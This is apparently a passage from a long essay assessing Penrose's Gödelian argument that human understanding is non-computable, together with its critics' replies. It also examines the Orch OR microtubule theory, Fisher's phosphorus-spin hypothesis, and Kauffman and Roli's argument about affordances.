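McDermott accepts Penrose's conclusion G but thinks it is harmless, because nobody should have supposed that mathematicians use a sound algorithm. In 1879, for example, Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood published the flaw. A program that makes such mistakes is not sound either, so Gödel's theorem does not stop it from being as good at mathematics as a person.

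Penrose replies that he is talking about what mathematicians can see in principle. Individuals make mistakes, but others can correct them, which requires some standard of correctness. He adds that if human mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, the sciences that depend on it would collapse too.

Penrose's reply about an ideal standard weakens the argument from insight, because the third step needs actual brains to do something that programs don't, and an ideal mathematician has no brain. He comes close to admitting this when he asks whether actual mathematicians might be wholly computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, and grants that this may seem "not unreasonable". He then asks how a mere computation could strive for a non-computable ideal. But an imperfect program can approximate a non-computable standard quite well. For instance, a program can run other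 programs for a while and correctly report many of those that halt, although no program gets every case right.

Penrose also tries to show that, even in practice, allowing for errors does not rescue the view that the mind is computational. He imagines a community of robot mathematicians that flags the claims it regards as unassailable. He argues that comparing many copies of the community could filter out the rare errors, and that only a finite number of claims would need checking. McDermott restates the idea with human mathematicians. He supposes that they have 500 years to decide whether a certain program halts and another 500 to look for errors, and that no wrong answer to a sufficiently short question survives. Following Penrose, he shows that any algorithm this reliable must fail to settle some short question about halting.

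McDermott calls that result "quite ingenious", but he points out that Penrose's argument requires people to be able to answer the question on which the algorithm fails. To answer it, they would have to know that the algorithm is reliable, and an algorithm that reproduced a whole mathematical community would have to include much of its surroundings too. McDermott doubts that anyone could establish that such an algorithm was reliable. Penrose complains that McDermott never addresses his actual argument, and says the critics should explain why no computational procedure could weed out a finite number of errors.

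The critics do not have to explain that, because a procedure of this kind could exist without anyone knowing which one it is. For any finite list of questions, some table contains exactly the right answers.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who also commented on the book in *Psyche*, objected that everything a person ever says or writes is finite, so some program could reproduce it. Penrose answers that a stored list of replies would have to cover every conversation that might have happened. Even a hundred yes-or-no questions allow about 10³⁰ different sequences of answers. This rules out a stored list, but not a program that computes its replies during the conversation.

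### A sound program that nobody can certify

Chalmers is willing to grant that people are fundamentally sound, but suggests that a sound program might capture our reasoning even if we cannot tell that it is sound. Penrose had argued that we could tell, because F consists of axioms and rules, and we would hardly rely on rules we found dubious. Chalmers replies that a simulation of a brain would look nothing like a list of axioms. Logicians can convert any program that accepts statements into axioms and rules, but a single one of those rules may be about as complicated as the whole program. We could use such a rule reliably without being able to check it.

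Gödel himself had left this possibility open. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are whole-number equations whose solvability no human could decide. He could not rule out a machine that proves exactly what human mathematicians can prove. People might even discover such a machine by experiment, but they could never prove it sound.

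Penrose grants that such a machine is logically possible but argues that it is far-fetched. It would have to handle questions that go beyond Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, and these made no difference to whether our ancestors survived. Natural selection could more plausibly have favoured a general ability to understand, which people later applied to mathematics. If engineers built the machine instead, they would know the procedures they had used, including any for learning, and he argues that they could work out from these the formal system it embodied.

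The evolutionary argument has become more important to Penrose. In *Can computers become conscious?*, his notes for a 2016 debate with Penrose, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Penrose suggested dropping Gödel's theorem and relying on evolution alone. Aaronson replies that claims that something could not have evolved have a poor record in biology. Evolution may well have favoured a general ability over a specialised theorem-prover, but that ability could still be an algorithm, and Penrose needs Gödel's theorem to show that it isn't. The engineers could also know how a learning program was trained without knowing that everything it goes on to assert is true.

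### Systems that trust themselves

Against the second argument, Chalmers uses an idea that he credits to Daryl McCullough, another of the commentators. It begins with a reasoner who can do arithmetic, can think about its own beliefs, and is certain that those beliefs are consistent. Chalmers writes B(X) for "I believe X" and, using Gödel's method, constructs a sentence S such that

S is true if and only if B(S) is false.

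In effect, S means "I do not believe S". The reasoner can now argue, "If I believed S, I would notice that I believed it. I would also believe that I didn't, since that is what S means, so my beliefs would be inconsistent. They are consistent, so I don't believe S. That is what S means, so S is true." The reasoner now believes S, which contradicts its conclusion that it doesn't.

This derivation does not require the reasoner to be a program. Chalmers concludes that Penrose has blamed the wrong assumption. Penrose's second argument also relies on a mathematician who is certain of being sound, and that certainty produces a contradiction whether or not F captures the mathematician's reasoning. We may be sound, but we cannot be unassailably certain of it.

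Penrose finds this too drastic, since mathematicians do trust their methods of proof. He instead limits what the reasoner may assert. He considers a reasoner that only makes claims of the form "this computation never halts", and makes exactly the true ones. It can privately reflect that all its claims are true without contradiction, because S is not a claim about whether a computation halts, so the reasoner never asserts it. Penrose compares this to set theory, where it is safe to reason about sets and sets of sets, but reasoning about the set of all sets leads to paradox. He says he had imposed this limit throughout the book.

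The example shows that self-trust need not lead to contradiction, but it may not rescue the second argument. In that argument, the mathematician also draws conclusions from the supposition "I am F", which is not a claim about halting, and F′ is sound only if those conclusions are reliable too. So Penrose has to trust more of the mathematician's reasoning than the limit covers.

Feferman, a leading logician, found several errors in how *Shadows of the Mind* handles Gödel's theorem, but they weaken Penrose's argument less than their number suggests. The most important error concerns ω-consistency, a stronger condition than consistency. A system is ω-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a property but also proves, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the number does not have it. Penrose treated the statement that a system is ω-consistent as a claim that some computation never halts,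 but the statement is logically more complicated.

Another of Penrose's errors shows why consistency alone is not a good reason to trust a system. He wrote that if F is consistent, it remains consistent when G(F) is added as an axiom. Feferman's counterexample is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem, this new system is still consistent. But adding its Gödel sentence amounts to adding that the new system is consistent, which implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent too and so contradicts the false axiom.

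Penrose accepted the technical corrections and replaced ω-consistency with ordinary consistency in later printings. Feferman agreed that the errors do not by themselves undermine Penrose's conclusions, though he thought they should make readers cautious.

### One standard for people and another for machines

Aaronson objects that Penrose compares a machine confined to one formal system with a person who may look at the system from outside. Penrose may be able to see directly which systems are consistent, Aaronson says, but he himself has to use trial and error. He is very confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory seems consistent to him. He has no idea whether it stays consistent if one adds an axiom asserting that a certain enormous kind of infinite set exists. Gödel's theorem does not prevent a program from using the same fallible process he uses to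 make these guesses.

The AI pioneer John McCarthy (1995) makes a similar objection in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*. Penrose reasons about formal systems in general and, like everybody, provisionally prefers simple explanations to complicated ones. McCarthy sees no reason why a program could not do both, but Penrose never seems to consider programs that can.

Penrose would presumably give the same answer here as he does to the argument from error. He is interested in what people can establish beyond doubt, so a good guess about consistency does not count. But if guesses don't count, it is hard to find cases in which people can do something programs can't. Everyone can see that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but a program with stronger axioms can prove it. A case that separated people from all programs would involve a system so strong that experts are unsure whether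 it is consistent.

Repeating Gödel's construction does not settle the matter either. A robot can add G(F) to its axioms, then add the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and continue through infinitely many stages and beyond. Turing showed in 1939 that a suitable series of such additions proves every true claim that a computation never halts. Feferman and Penrose agree that no algorithm can carry out the whole process in advance, because past the infinite stages someone has to choose how to describe each new stage, and that choice can be wrong. Penrose would say that understanding guides the choice, but nobody has shown that human understanding can do so indefinitely.

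### Beyond the oracles

Penrose acknowledges that his reasoning rules out much more than computers. It also applies to oracle machines, which are imaginary Turing machines with one extra command that reports whether any given Turing machine halts on a given input. An oracle machine could therefore determine immediately that C(k, k) never halts. But one can also make a numbered list of all the oracle machines and apply the same four steps of the halting argument to any oracle machine meant to recognise which of their computations never halt. There will be a computation that the machine fails to recognise as non-halting, even though anyone who knows the machine is sound can see that the computation never halts.

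If Penrose is right, human understanding cannot be an oracle machine either. It also cannot be a machine with a stronger oracle that answers questions about oracle machines, and the same holds for a very long series of still stronger oracles. Penrose calls this conclusion "rather alarming" in *Shadows of the Mind*.

Penrose needs a law of physics that is not only non-computable but also beyond the reach of every level of oracle machine, and nobody has a candidate. The toy universe he describes in *Shadows of the Mind* does not meet this requirement. It evolves according to whether certain sets of shapes, each made of equal squares joined edge to edge, can cover an endless flat surface without gaps or overlaps. A program that searches for a finite region the shapes cannot cover halts exactly when they cannot cover the whole surface, so an oracle machine, which can tell whether any ordinary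 program halts, could predict this universe. Objective reduction, the gravitational collapse of quantum states he proposes, would have to be beyond all oracle machines, but in 1996 he described his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable at all as "far from conclusive".

The result also strengthens Chalmers' suspicion about the source of the problem. If the same reasoning defeats ordinary programs, oracle machines and everything on the ladder above them, what matters may be that they are all definite procedures that someone is supposed to know to be sound, rather than that they are programs. Penrose instead concludes that understanding is something very mysterious. Aaronson adds that even if brains could solve the halting problem, he does not see how this would help explain consciousness, since an oracle seems just as "robotic" as a Turing machine.

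### Where logicians think the argument fails

Logicians do not dispute Gödel's theorem or the halting argument, and conclusion G is fairly uncontroversial too. Most of them reject the step from G to the claim that human mathematics is not computable, but they disagree about why it fails. McDermott blames the assumption that human reasoning is sound. Chalmers blames the assumption that we know we are sound. He thinks rejecting soundness itself concedes too much, because our ability to see that Gödel sentences are true would then depend on our errors. George Boolos, introducing Gödel's 1951 lecture, questioned whether the claim that a mind is a Turing machine has a clear enough meaning to be refuted.

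Later work has made part of this precise. In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt studied an idealised knower that never knows anything false, draws every logical consequence of what it knows, and knows these facts about itself. Such a knower cannot know of any particular machine that it is that machine. But in 2000 Timothy Carlson proved that it can know, without contradiction, that it is some machine or other. This weakens the simple argument, because the knower has all the self-trust Penrose requires and may still be a machine. The knower avoids Chalmers' paradox because Reinhardt's formal language does not allow sentences such as "I do not believe this sentence".

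The philosopher Peter Koellner drew on these results in his two-part paper *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized* (2018). He showed that, once one spells out the assumptions, Gödel's cautious either-or statement is provable, but the arguments Lucas and Penrose gave for its first half fail. Penrose's second argument relies on a notion of truth that applies to sentences which are themselves about truth. Koellner examined the argument within a formal theory of this kind of truth and found that it fails there too. A defender could propose a different theory of truth, but would then have to show that the theory is consistent and that the argument works in it.

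Some who reject Penrose's argument agree with its conclusion. Feferman was convinced that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but Penrose's use of Gödel's theorem did not strengthen that conviction. He thought that mathematicians find their proofs through a mixture of rough reasoning, insight and inspiration for which there are no general rules.

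## How quantum processes in neurons are supposed to work

If Penrose is right about mathematicians, their brains contain a physical process that no program can imitate. He still has to identify a process that does this, works inside a living cell and affects what the person thinks. The best-known proposal, which he developed with Hameroff, is Orch OR ("orchestrated objective reduction"), in which conscious moments are collapses of quantum states in microtubules. Matthew Fisher, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has proposed a different mechanism, in which the nuclei of phosphorus atoms help neurons fire together. Fisher's aim is more modest, and even if his mechanism were real, it would not be the process Penrose needs, because a program could still imitate it.

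### Why Penrose looks to collapse

Between measurements, a quantum state evolves smoothly under the Schrödinger equation, and a program with enough time can calculate the result. Penrose considers the physics of ordinary nerve signals computable too. In the textbook account, collapse adds only randomness, which would not help a mathematician see that a statement is true.

Penrose still looks to collapse for the missing process, because he thinks the textbook account of it is incomplete. A measuring device consists of atoms that obey the Schrödinger equation, so it should end up in a superposition of readings, yet people only ever see one. In *Consciousness in the universe*, Hameroff and Penrose (2014) reject the usual solutions to this problem. One is that a conscious observer causes the collapse, which they think puts consciousness outside science. Another appeals to decoherence, which they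 regard as a practical recipe and not an account of what really happens. Penrose instead proposes objective reduction, in which large enough superpositions collapse by themselves.

### Gravity and the time a superposition lasts

In Einstein's general relativity, mass curves space and time, so an object in a superposition of two places should come with a superposition of two slightly different curvatures. Nobody has an accepted theory of such a state. Penrose proposes that it is unstable and lasts, on average, for a time

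τ ≈ ħ/E_G.

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E_G measures how much the two arrangements of mass differ gravitationally. For a solid object in two places, E_G is the energy it would take to start with two overlapping copies of the object and move one to the other location against the gravitational pull between them. Heavier objects have a larger E_G and collapse sooner. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a lone electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years or more, whereas a ten-kilogram cat that was both dead and alive would collapse in less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds. The formula gives an average, like the half-life of a radioactive atom, so a single collapse may come earlier or later. The physicist Lajos Diósi had already published a similar rule, so physicists call this the Diósi–Penrose proposal.

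A collapse after 25 milliseconds needs

E_G ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) / 0.025 ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ joules.

This is about a trillion times less than the typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature. (The 2014 review gives 10⁻²⁹ joules for the same case, which does not fit its own formula.) Critics have asked how such a small energy could move a protein. Hameroff and Penrose answer that it doesn't have to, because E_G only determines how long the superposition lasts. Penrose had made a related point in 1996, arguing that Einstein's view of gravity requires a change in quantum theory and that this change would matter in the brain. He was not claiming that gravitational forces themselves matter there.

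### How many tubulins it takes

The 25-millisecond figure comes from brain waves at around 40 cycles per second, which often accompany consciousness. The original version of Orch OR assigns one conscious moment to each cycle. The next question is how much of the brain would have to be in superposition for a collapse to happen that quickly.

Nearly all the mass of a protein is in its atomic nuclei, so Hameroff and Penrose suppose that each nucleus is in two places about its own width apart. For one carbon nucleus, they use the estimate

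E = Gm²/a,

where G is the gravitational constant, m is the mass of the nucleus (2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms) and a is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. That comes to about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, so reaching the threshold takes some 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. Hameroff and Penrose put the requirement at roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, the protein units that make up microtubules. A tubulin has about the mass of 9,000 carbon atoms, which would give twice their number, but they call all these figures extremely rough.

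A neuron contains about a billion tubulins. If one in a thousand takes part, a collapse after 25 milliseconds involves 20,000 neurons, which is close to common estimates of how many neurons a conscious thought involves. The match is less impressive than it looks because it depends on the assumed fraction. With one in a hundred, the result would be 2,000 neurons, and with one in ten thousand, 200,000. Hameroff and Penrose support one in a thousand by analogy with superconductors, in which only a small part of the material is in the collective quantum state.

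### From tubulin to synapse

When Penrose published *The Emperor's New Mind*, he did not know about microtubules and had no biological setting for his idea. Hameroff had been arguing since the 1980s that microtubules process information. In his model, each tubulin acts as a bit that switches under the influence of its neighbours. A single neuron's billion tubulins, each switching ten million times a second, would perform 10¹⁶ operations per second, as many as standard estimates give for the whole brain. But Hameroff came to think that more computing would not explain experience. He and Penrose began working together in the early 1990s.

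Microtubules are hollow tubes 25 nanometres across, with walls usually made of thirteen columns of tubulin. In cells that divide, they repeatedly break down and re-form. Neurons do not divide, so their microtubules can stay intact indefinitely, which would be useful for storing information.

**Superposition.** Each tubulin contains 32 ring-shaped groups of atoms whose electrons can move fairly freely. The tubulin is in one state when the electrons shift towards one side, and in a second state when they shift towards the other. Orch OR requires tubulins to be in both states at once. An electron shift of a nanometre would move a nearby carbon nucleus by about the nucleus's own width, the separation assumed in the calculation above. In early versions of the theory, the whole protein changed shape. Critics objected that this would need too much energy and give off too much heat, and Hameroff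 and Penrose now agree. They also suggest that the two states might instead be directions of electron spin.

**Shielding.** The superposition must not become entangled with its surroundings before it reaches the threshold. Otherwise, the surroundings contribute most of the mass, so the collapse comes too soon. Its result is also random, because the state of the surroundings is random, and this would hide any non-computable influence. Hameroff and Penrose suggest several kinds of protection. The rings sit in oily pockets that keep water out, while ordered water and a gel of the protein actin might surround the microtubule. Energy from the cell might also keep the tubulins vibrating in step, somewhat as energy pumped into a laser keeps its light waves in step. The most disputed question about the theory is whether this protection would be enough.

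**Orchestration.** Signals arriving at synapses from other neurons set the states of the tubulins. The microtubules then carry out something like a quantum computation while the neuron adds up its inputs, before it either fires or stays quiet. A shielded system cannot receive signals, so the microtubules would have to alternate between isolation and contact, perhaps 40 times a second. Entanglement would spread to other neurons through gap junctions, small openings that connect the interiors of neighbouring cells.

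In Hameroff and Penrose's theory, when the superposition reaches the threshold, it collapses into one pattern of tubulin states and a moment of experience occurs. They hold that every collapse in the universe, including those in rocks and dust, comes with a trace of "proto-conscious" experience that has no meaning or content. Orchestration distinguishes a thought from these traces. The theory assumes rather than derives that collapse involves experience, so that assumption would still need support even if we had a complete account of microtubules.

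**Effect on the neuron.** The remaining pattern could influence whether the neuron fires. It could also affect learning by helping to direct the motor proteins that carry supplies along microtubules to synapses. Penrose suggested in 1996 that microtubules could act on synapses through the actin in dendritic spines, the small bumps where many neurons receive signals. A single collapse might then adjust many synapses across thousands of neurons at once.

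In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose added a version that makes the shielding easier. Two vibrations at slightly different frequencies produce a slow pulse, or beat, at the difference between them, as two mistuned violin strings do. Frequencies of 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz would beat 40 times a second. The superposition would then have to survive for only about 10⁻⁸ seconds, but by the same formula it would have to be much larger. They estimate that it would take about a billion neurons, or one percent of the brain, counting every tubulin in those neurons rather than one in a thousand.

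### Which state, not when

None of the steps so far is non-computable. Maudlin understood Penrose to mean that the exact timing of each collapse was the non-computable part. Penrose replied that he had never said so, though he admitted that *Shadows of the Mind* was not at all specific about what he did mean. He meant that the non-computable part was which of the superposed states remains after the collapse. He did not rule out that the timing might matter too, since nobody has the full theory.

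The Orch OR formula τ ≈ ħ/E_G gives the average time to collapse but does not determine which state survives, and Penrose's argument depends on how that state is selected. In Diósi's version of the idea, the selection is random. If he were right, the whole process could happen as Hameroff and Penrose describe it, with the same number of tubulins and the same shielding, and the brain would still do nothing beyond what a program with a source of random numbers could do. For a non-random selection, Hameroff and Penrose rely on "non-computational new physics", which they do not specify.

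In the beat version, a collapse leaves the tubulins oscillating between the two positions and fixes only where the oscillation is in its cycle. This makes it harder to see what the collapse would select, because it isn't clear how fixing the point in a cycle would favour one thought over another. Hameroff and Penrose describe the whole idea as tentative.

### Why Hameroff connects anaesthetics with microtubules

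The anaesthetic gases that Hameroff works with seem to offer a way to find out what consciousness depends on, because they abolish it while leaving neurons largely able to send signals along their fibres. The gases act through weak attractions between their electrons and those of surrounding molecules, in oily pockets inside proteins. Tubulin has such pockets, and in computer models anaesthetic molecules settle in a channel that runs alongside its rings. Hameroff and Penrose propose that the molecules disturb the shifting electrons there and so stop the tubulins from acting together.

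Researchers studying how anaesthetics work have usually looked at proteins in the neuron's outer membrane. Hameroff and Penrose think the evidence now favours microtubules, and they cite an experiment on tadpoles. But even if anaesthetics do act on microtubules, this would not show that quantum processes are involved, because by Hameroff and Penrose's own account an anaesthetic would disrupt classical signalling between tubulins as well as quantum computing. So the link with anaesthesia, if it holds, is much better evidence that microtubules play a role in consciousness than that quantum collapses do.

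### What a collapse has to do with a new idea

Hameroff and Penrose do not explain how a collapse would make someone drop a false assumption about a problem. The closest they come is a remark about pictures that people can see in two ways, such as the outline that looks like either a vase or two faces. They suggest that the brain holds both readings in an unconscious superposition, which then collapses into a conscious perception of one.

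Seeing the faces after seeing the vase feels a little like an insight, but the picture supplies both readings, and most people find the second one quickly. People stuck on the nine-dot problem have no second reading available. For a collapse to help them, the idea of drawing outside the square would already have to be among the superposed alternatives, and something must have put it there. In Orch OR, the Schrödinger equation governs everything up to the collapse, so the part of the process that comes up with the idea is computable. A defender could say that the superposition contains many half-formed ideas and that the non-computable step picks the one that will work. That would at least be a definite hypothesis, but it would need to explain how a physical law about gravity favours good ideas, and Hameroff and Penrose do not offer an explanation.

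Another difficulty is that the theory does not distinguish a moment of insight from any other conscious moment. At 40 conscious moments a second, a child who takes 45 seconds to solve the puzzle of Bobo's high shelf has about 1,800 of them. In one of them she sees that the box can be a step, but all of them are supposed to end in a collapse that involves the same non-computable selection.

Penrose wrote in a 1996 reply that understanding was the only mental quality for which he had been able to argue that non-computable ingredients are necessary, although he believed they were essential to the others too. His example of understanding was a set of chess problems, some designed to be easy for people but hard for the computers of the time, which tried all the possibilities. The problems illustrate an ability that he thinks the physics must explain, but they do not connect that ability to tubulins.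 He also cautioned that finding the right physical theory would not by itself resolve the mystery of the mind.

### Fisher's phosphorus nuclei

In *Are we quantum computers, or merely clever robots?*, Fisher (2017) recalls that he and other physicists were sceptical of Penrose's arguments and sometimes laughed at them. His interest began with lithium, a psychiatric drug he has taken, and an old report that two lithium isotopes affected rats differently. Isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, but their nuclei differ. He decided to assume that the brain uses quantum processing, then asked what parts that would require and whether biology has them.

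In *Quantum Cognition*, Fisher (2015) starts by choosing a nucleus to serve as the qubit. Many nuclei have spin, which makes them behave like tiny magnets, and a nucleus with spin ½ has two basic states, up and down. Nuclei with larger spins also respond to electric fields, and the strong, constantly changing fields in water soon destroy their quantum state. *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) explains that hydrogen and phosphorus are the only biologically important elements whose nuclei have spin ½. Fisher chooses phosphorus. Cells contain a lot of it, mostly in phosphate ions, in which four oxygen atoms surround each phosphorus atom. Ordinary oxygen nuclei have no spin, so they do not disturb the phosphorus nucleus.

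A free phosphate ion can drift across a cell in about a hundredth of a second, but hydrogen nuclei from the water keep attaching to it and destroy its quantum state within about a second. For longer storage, Fisher proposes the Posner molecule, a cluster of nine calcium atoms and six phosphates named after Aaron Posner, who noticed the arrangement in bone mineral in 1975. Calcium nuclei normally have no spin, and the cluster tumbles so fast in water that the magnetic disturbances from nearby hydrogen nuclei average out almost to nothing. Fisher estimated that the spins inside could last for a day. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025) cites a later estimate that entanglement between two Posner molecules lasts less than a second, and a suggestion that smaller clusters would preserve it for longer.

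The spins become entangled, in Fisher's account, when a cell splits pyrophosphate, a pair of phosphates joined together. Cells produce it when they use ATP, the molecule that supplies their energy. The two phosphorus spins in the pair can be in the state

(|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2,

called the singlet, in which they always point in opposite directions, or in one of three other states called triplets. To split the pair, an enzyme has to catch it and turn it through a quarter of a circle. The pair can turn clockwise or anticlockwise, and quantum theory adds up the contributions of both routes. In the singlet state they reinforce each other. In the triplet states they cancel by interference. A triplet pair therefore gets stuck, at least in Fisher's idealised model of the enzyme, and nearly all the phosphates that come out are singlets. They stay entangled as they drift apart, and if they end up in different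 Posner molecules, those molecules are entangled too.

### From entangled molecules to neurons firing together

The entanglement can affect a neuron only if some chemical reaction depends on it. Fisher proposes that the binding of two Posner molecules is such a reaction. The six spins in a molecule have a joint state with a label, 0, 1 or −1, which describes how the state changes when the molecule turns through 120 degrees. A molecule can be in a superposition of states with all three labels. Fisher calculates that two touching molecules can bind only if their labels add to zero, so the binding acts as a measurement.

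In an idealised case with four molecules, A is entangled with A′ and B with B′. The labels in each pair are random but always add up to zero. If A and B meet in one neuron, they bind with a probability of one in three. When they do, the labels of A′ and B′ must also add up to zero, so A′ and B′ will bind if they meet in another neuron. The chance that both reactions happen is therefore one in three, compared with one in nine if the molecules were not entangled.

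Ordinary matching labels, fixed when the pairs formed, would produce the same numbers. So in this example the neurons are correlated, but they don't yet perform a quantum computation. Fisher thinks larger groups of entangled molecules could do more complex processing, and *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (2017) investigates which tasks they could perform in principle.

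Posner molecules also have to get inside neurons. When a neuron releases the chemical messenger glutamate, small sacs called vesicles merge with its outer membrane and empty their contents outside the cell. The neuron then pulls the vesicles back in, and they may bring in some of the surrounding fluid with Posner molecules in it. The inside of a vesicle soon turns acidic and the molecules dissolve. Fisher suggests that a protein that normally loads glutamate into vesicles also carries the loose phosphates out into the cell, where the phosphates, still entangled, form new Posner molecules.

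If two of these molecules bind, they can no longer tumble and they dissolve more easily, which releases eighteen calcium ions. The calcium triggers the release of more glutamate, which makes the next neuron more likely to fire. If their entangled partners are in a different neuron, the same sequence becomes more likely there, and the two neurons' effects on their neighbours are correlated. The neurons are not signalling to each other, since entanglement alone cannot carry a message.

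Fisher describes this as an intricate story with many links, and he thinks it is the only one available. According to *A New Spin on the Quantum Brain* (Ouellette, 2016), he believes that if phosphorus spins don't do quantum processing, quantum mechanics plays no part in cognition over longer periods.

### Quantum cognition without new physics

Fisher's proposal uses only standard quantum theory. It involves no objective reduction and no role for gravity, and measurement outcomes are random. Phosphorus spins therefore could not make the brain non-computable, just as qubits do not make a quantum computer non-computable. Fisher also suggests that people might build a quantum computer from the same molecules in a flask, so the spins would not set brains apart from all machines.

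Fisher's proposal is also not a theory of consciousness. He defines "quantum cognition" as nuclear spins influencing how readily neurons fire and signal, and he makes no claim about experience in his 2015 paper. In the 2017 talk he says that consciousness is real and needs a scientific explanation, but he does not claim to have one. Other writers have connected his work to consciousness. *Quantum panprotopsychism and the combination problem* (2024) uses his molecules in a theory in which the ingredients of experience belong to basic physics. Anyone who uses Fisher's work to argue that software cannot be conscious has to add a premise that connects it to experience.

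Even the word "cognition" may be too strong. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) takes the proposal seriously as chemistry. But it concludes that the effect would at most adjust the rates of ordinary neural processes, and would hardly give the brain a kind of thinking that a classical brain lacks.

Fisher does not explain insight. Correlated firing in distant parts of the brain might conceivably bring together two ideas that someone had never connected, such as a box and a step. But which phosphates end up in which neurons depends on where they drift, so it is unclear why they would link the neurons that matter for the problem. Ordinary synapses can also make distant neurons fire together, and they change with experience.

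## Two other routes from insight to quantum physics

Orch OR and Fisher's phosphorus-spin hypothesis leave it unclear how anyone comes to see that a box can serve as a step. Kauffman and Roli start from that ability in an argument posted in 2021 and published in a biology journal in 2023. Palmer starts from the moment a mathematician has a new idea. Neither argument depends on Gödel's theorem.

### Uses that nobody can list

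An affordance is a possible use of an object, such as sitting on a flat surface. Kauffman and Roli ask how many uses a screwdriver has. It can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door shut or scrape putty off a window. Tied to a stick, it can spear fish, and its owner can rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. Kauffman and Roli call the number of uses indefinite, because they don't think we can give a specific number or call it infinite. The uses have no natural order, and in general we cannot deduce one from another. For example, someone who knows that an engine block makes a good paperweight cannot deduce from this that its corners can crack open coconuts.

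People combine such uses when they improvise. In one of Kauffman and Roli's examples, someone stops a leak in the ceiling by wrapping a cork in a wax-soaked rag, stuffing it into the hole and holding it there with duct tape. The repair works because the cork is squashy, the wax keeps water out and the tape sticks. It doesn't matter that the cork floats or that the rag would burn. Kauffman and Roli hold that no theory could predict which properties of which objects will solve a problem.

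They conclude that a computer cannot find new uses. A program has descriptions of objects and rules for combining them, and it can deduce only what these imply. They compare this to building with Lego. The bricks allow a huge number of combinations, but only those the studs permit. Someone with sticky tape and a cutter can join and reshape the bricks in ways the rules don't cover.

Kauffman and Roli also claim that affordances are beyond set theory, and therefore beyond numbers and equations. This doesn't follow. We cannot prove that a screwdriver and an engine block have the same uses, but set theory doesn't require that we can. Mathematicians can also define 0 and 1 without mentioning tools. The claim about computers is more interesting, and it doesn't depend on this one.

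### Whether a program can find an unlisted use

Even when no algorithm can list every member of a set, finding some members can be easy. For example, no algorithm can list every program that runs forever, but a simple algorithm can find as many as anyone wants. If the uses of a screwdriver were like this, no program would find them all, but people don't find them all either.

Kauffman and Roli accept that a program could work out how to crack a coconut if it were told that the engine block has hard, sharp corners and that coconuts are breakable, and if it had a rule that breakable things break when they hit such corners. A lot then depends on how general the rules may be. Suppose a program simulates the puzzle with the bucket and the pipe cleaner, using the stiffness of the wire, the shape of the bucket and the laws of motion. It bends the simulated wire at random, tries to lift the bucket,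 and keeps the shapes that come closest to working. Eventually it makes a hook, although the programmer never described one.

Kauffman and Roli could reply that the hook was already implicit in the physics. But then a program that includes enough physics has countless uses implicit in it, including the one with the coconut, and the limit they describe is weak. If they mean only uses that somebody has written down, the simulated hook is a counterexample. Their claim therefore seems to be either false or not a serious problem for AI.

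A better objection is that a simulation includes only the properties its programmer thought of. A robot is less limited because it handles real objects, which have all their properties whether or not anyone has described them. Kauffman and Roli have two answers. One is that the robot would have to attach new symbols to new patterns in what it senses. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who says that turning the physical world into signals "is not computation", and they infer that no algorithm can solve the problem. But a camera can do that conversion, and the algorithm can work on the camera's output. Learning programs already sort such data into categories that nobody defined for them.

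Their other answer is about time. To crack the coconut, the robot might have to turn the engine block 40 degrees, tip it to 24 degrees, pick up the coconut, and swing it against a corner without destroying it. After turning the block, the robot cannot tell whether it is any closer to success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the task takes five steps with 100 options each, and that each attempt takes ten seconds. If the robot learns nothing until the end, it has ten billion sequences to try, which would take over 3,000 years. If it could tell after each step whether it was right, it would need at most 500 attempts, or less than an hour and a half.

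This is a good argument against blind search, but it shows only that finding new uses would be slow. Kauffman and Roli conclude that a robot would rarely succeed in the time it has. The robot could also try things in a simulation first, or reason backwards from the goal of cracking a coconut to the need for something hard with a corner. Kauffman and Roli also say that evolution finds new uses without anyone perceiving them. The lungs of some early fish became swim bladders through mutation and selection, and a program can also vary things at random and keep what works.

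Kauffman and Roli say that people, unlike the robot, easily improvise in several steps. People often do, but most five-year-olds do not think of bending a pipe cleaner into a hook.

### Relevance without quantum physics

An engine block has a weight, a colour, a serial number and a temperature, but few of these matter to someone trying to crack open a coconut with it. Kauffman and Roli regard picking out what matters as a general form of the frame problem in AI. A program would never finish if it checked every fact for relevance, but if it checked only a fixed list, it would miss anything relevant that wasn't on the list.

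In *How organisms come to know the world* (2022), Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Kauffman based a case against human-level AI on such difficulties, without relying on quantum physics. Organisms have to keep themselves alive, so they have goals of their own and some things matter to them. An algorithm, on this view, has only the goals and categories that somebody gave it. Jaeger and colleagues extended the argument in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). An agent has to turn a vague situation into a definite problem before it can apply any rules, and they argue that no algorithm can completely capture how organisms do this. They attribute this ability to how living things continually build and maintain themselves, and conclude that thought and consciousness are not computational.

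Jaeger and colleagues' argument may be the best version of the claim that programs cannot do what insight does, because turning a vague situation into a definite problem is very close to choosing a frame. But it explains the difference between brains and programs by the organisation of living things rather than by quantum effects. They attribute the ability to define problems even to bacteria, so it would not be special to human insight.

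Their argument doesn't justify the step from "not completely captured" to "not captured". Weather programs don't completely capture the weather, but they forecast it well enough to be useful. If relevance depends on ordinary chemistry, a sufficiently detailed simulation of an organism should behave much as the organism does. A defender could reply that the simulation isn't alive and that nothing really matters to it. That may be true, but it is no longer a claim about which problems a program can solve.

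### From possible uses to a quantum mind

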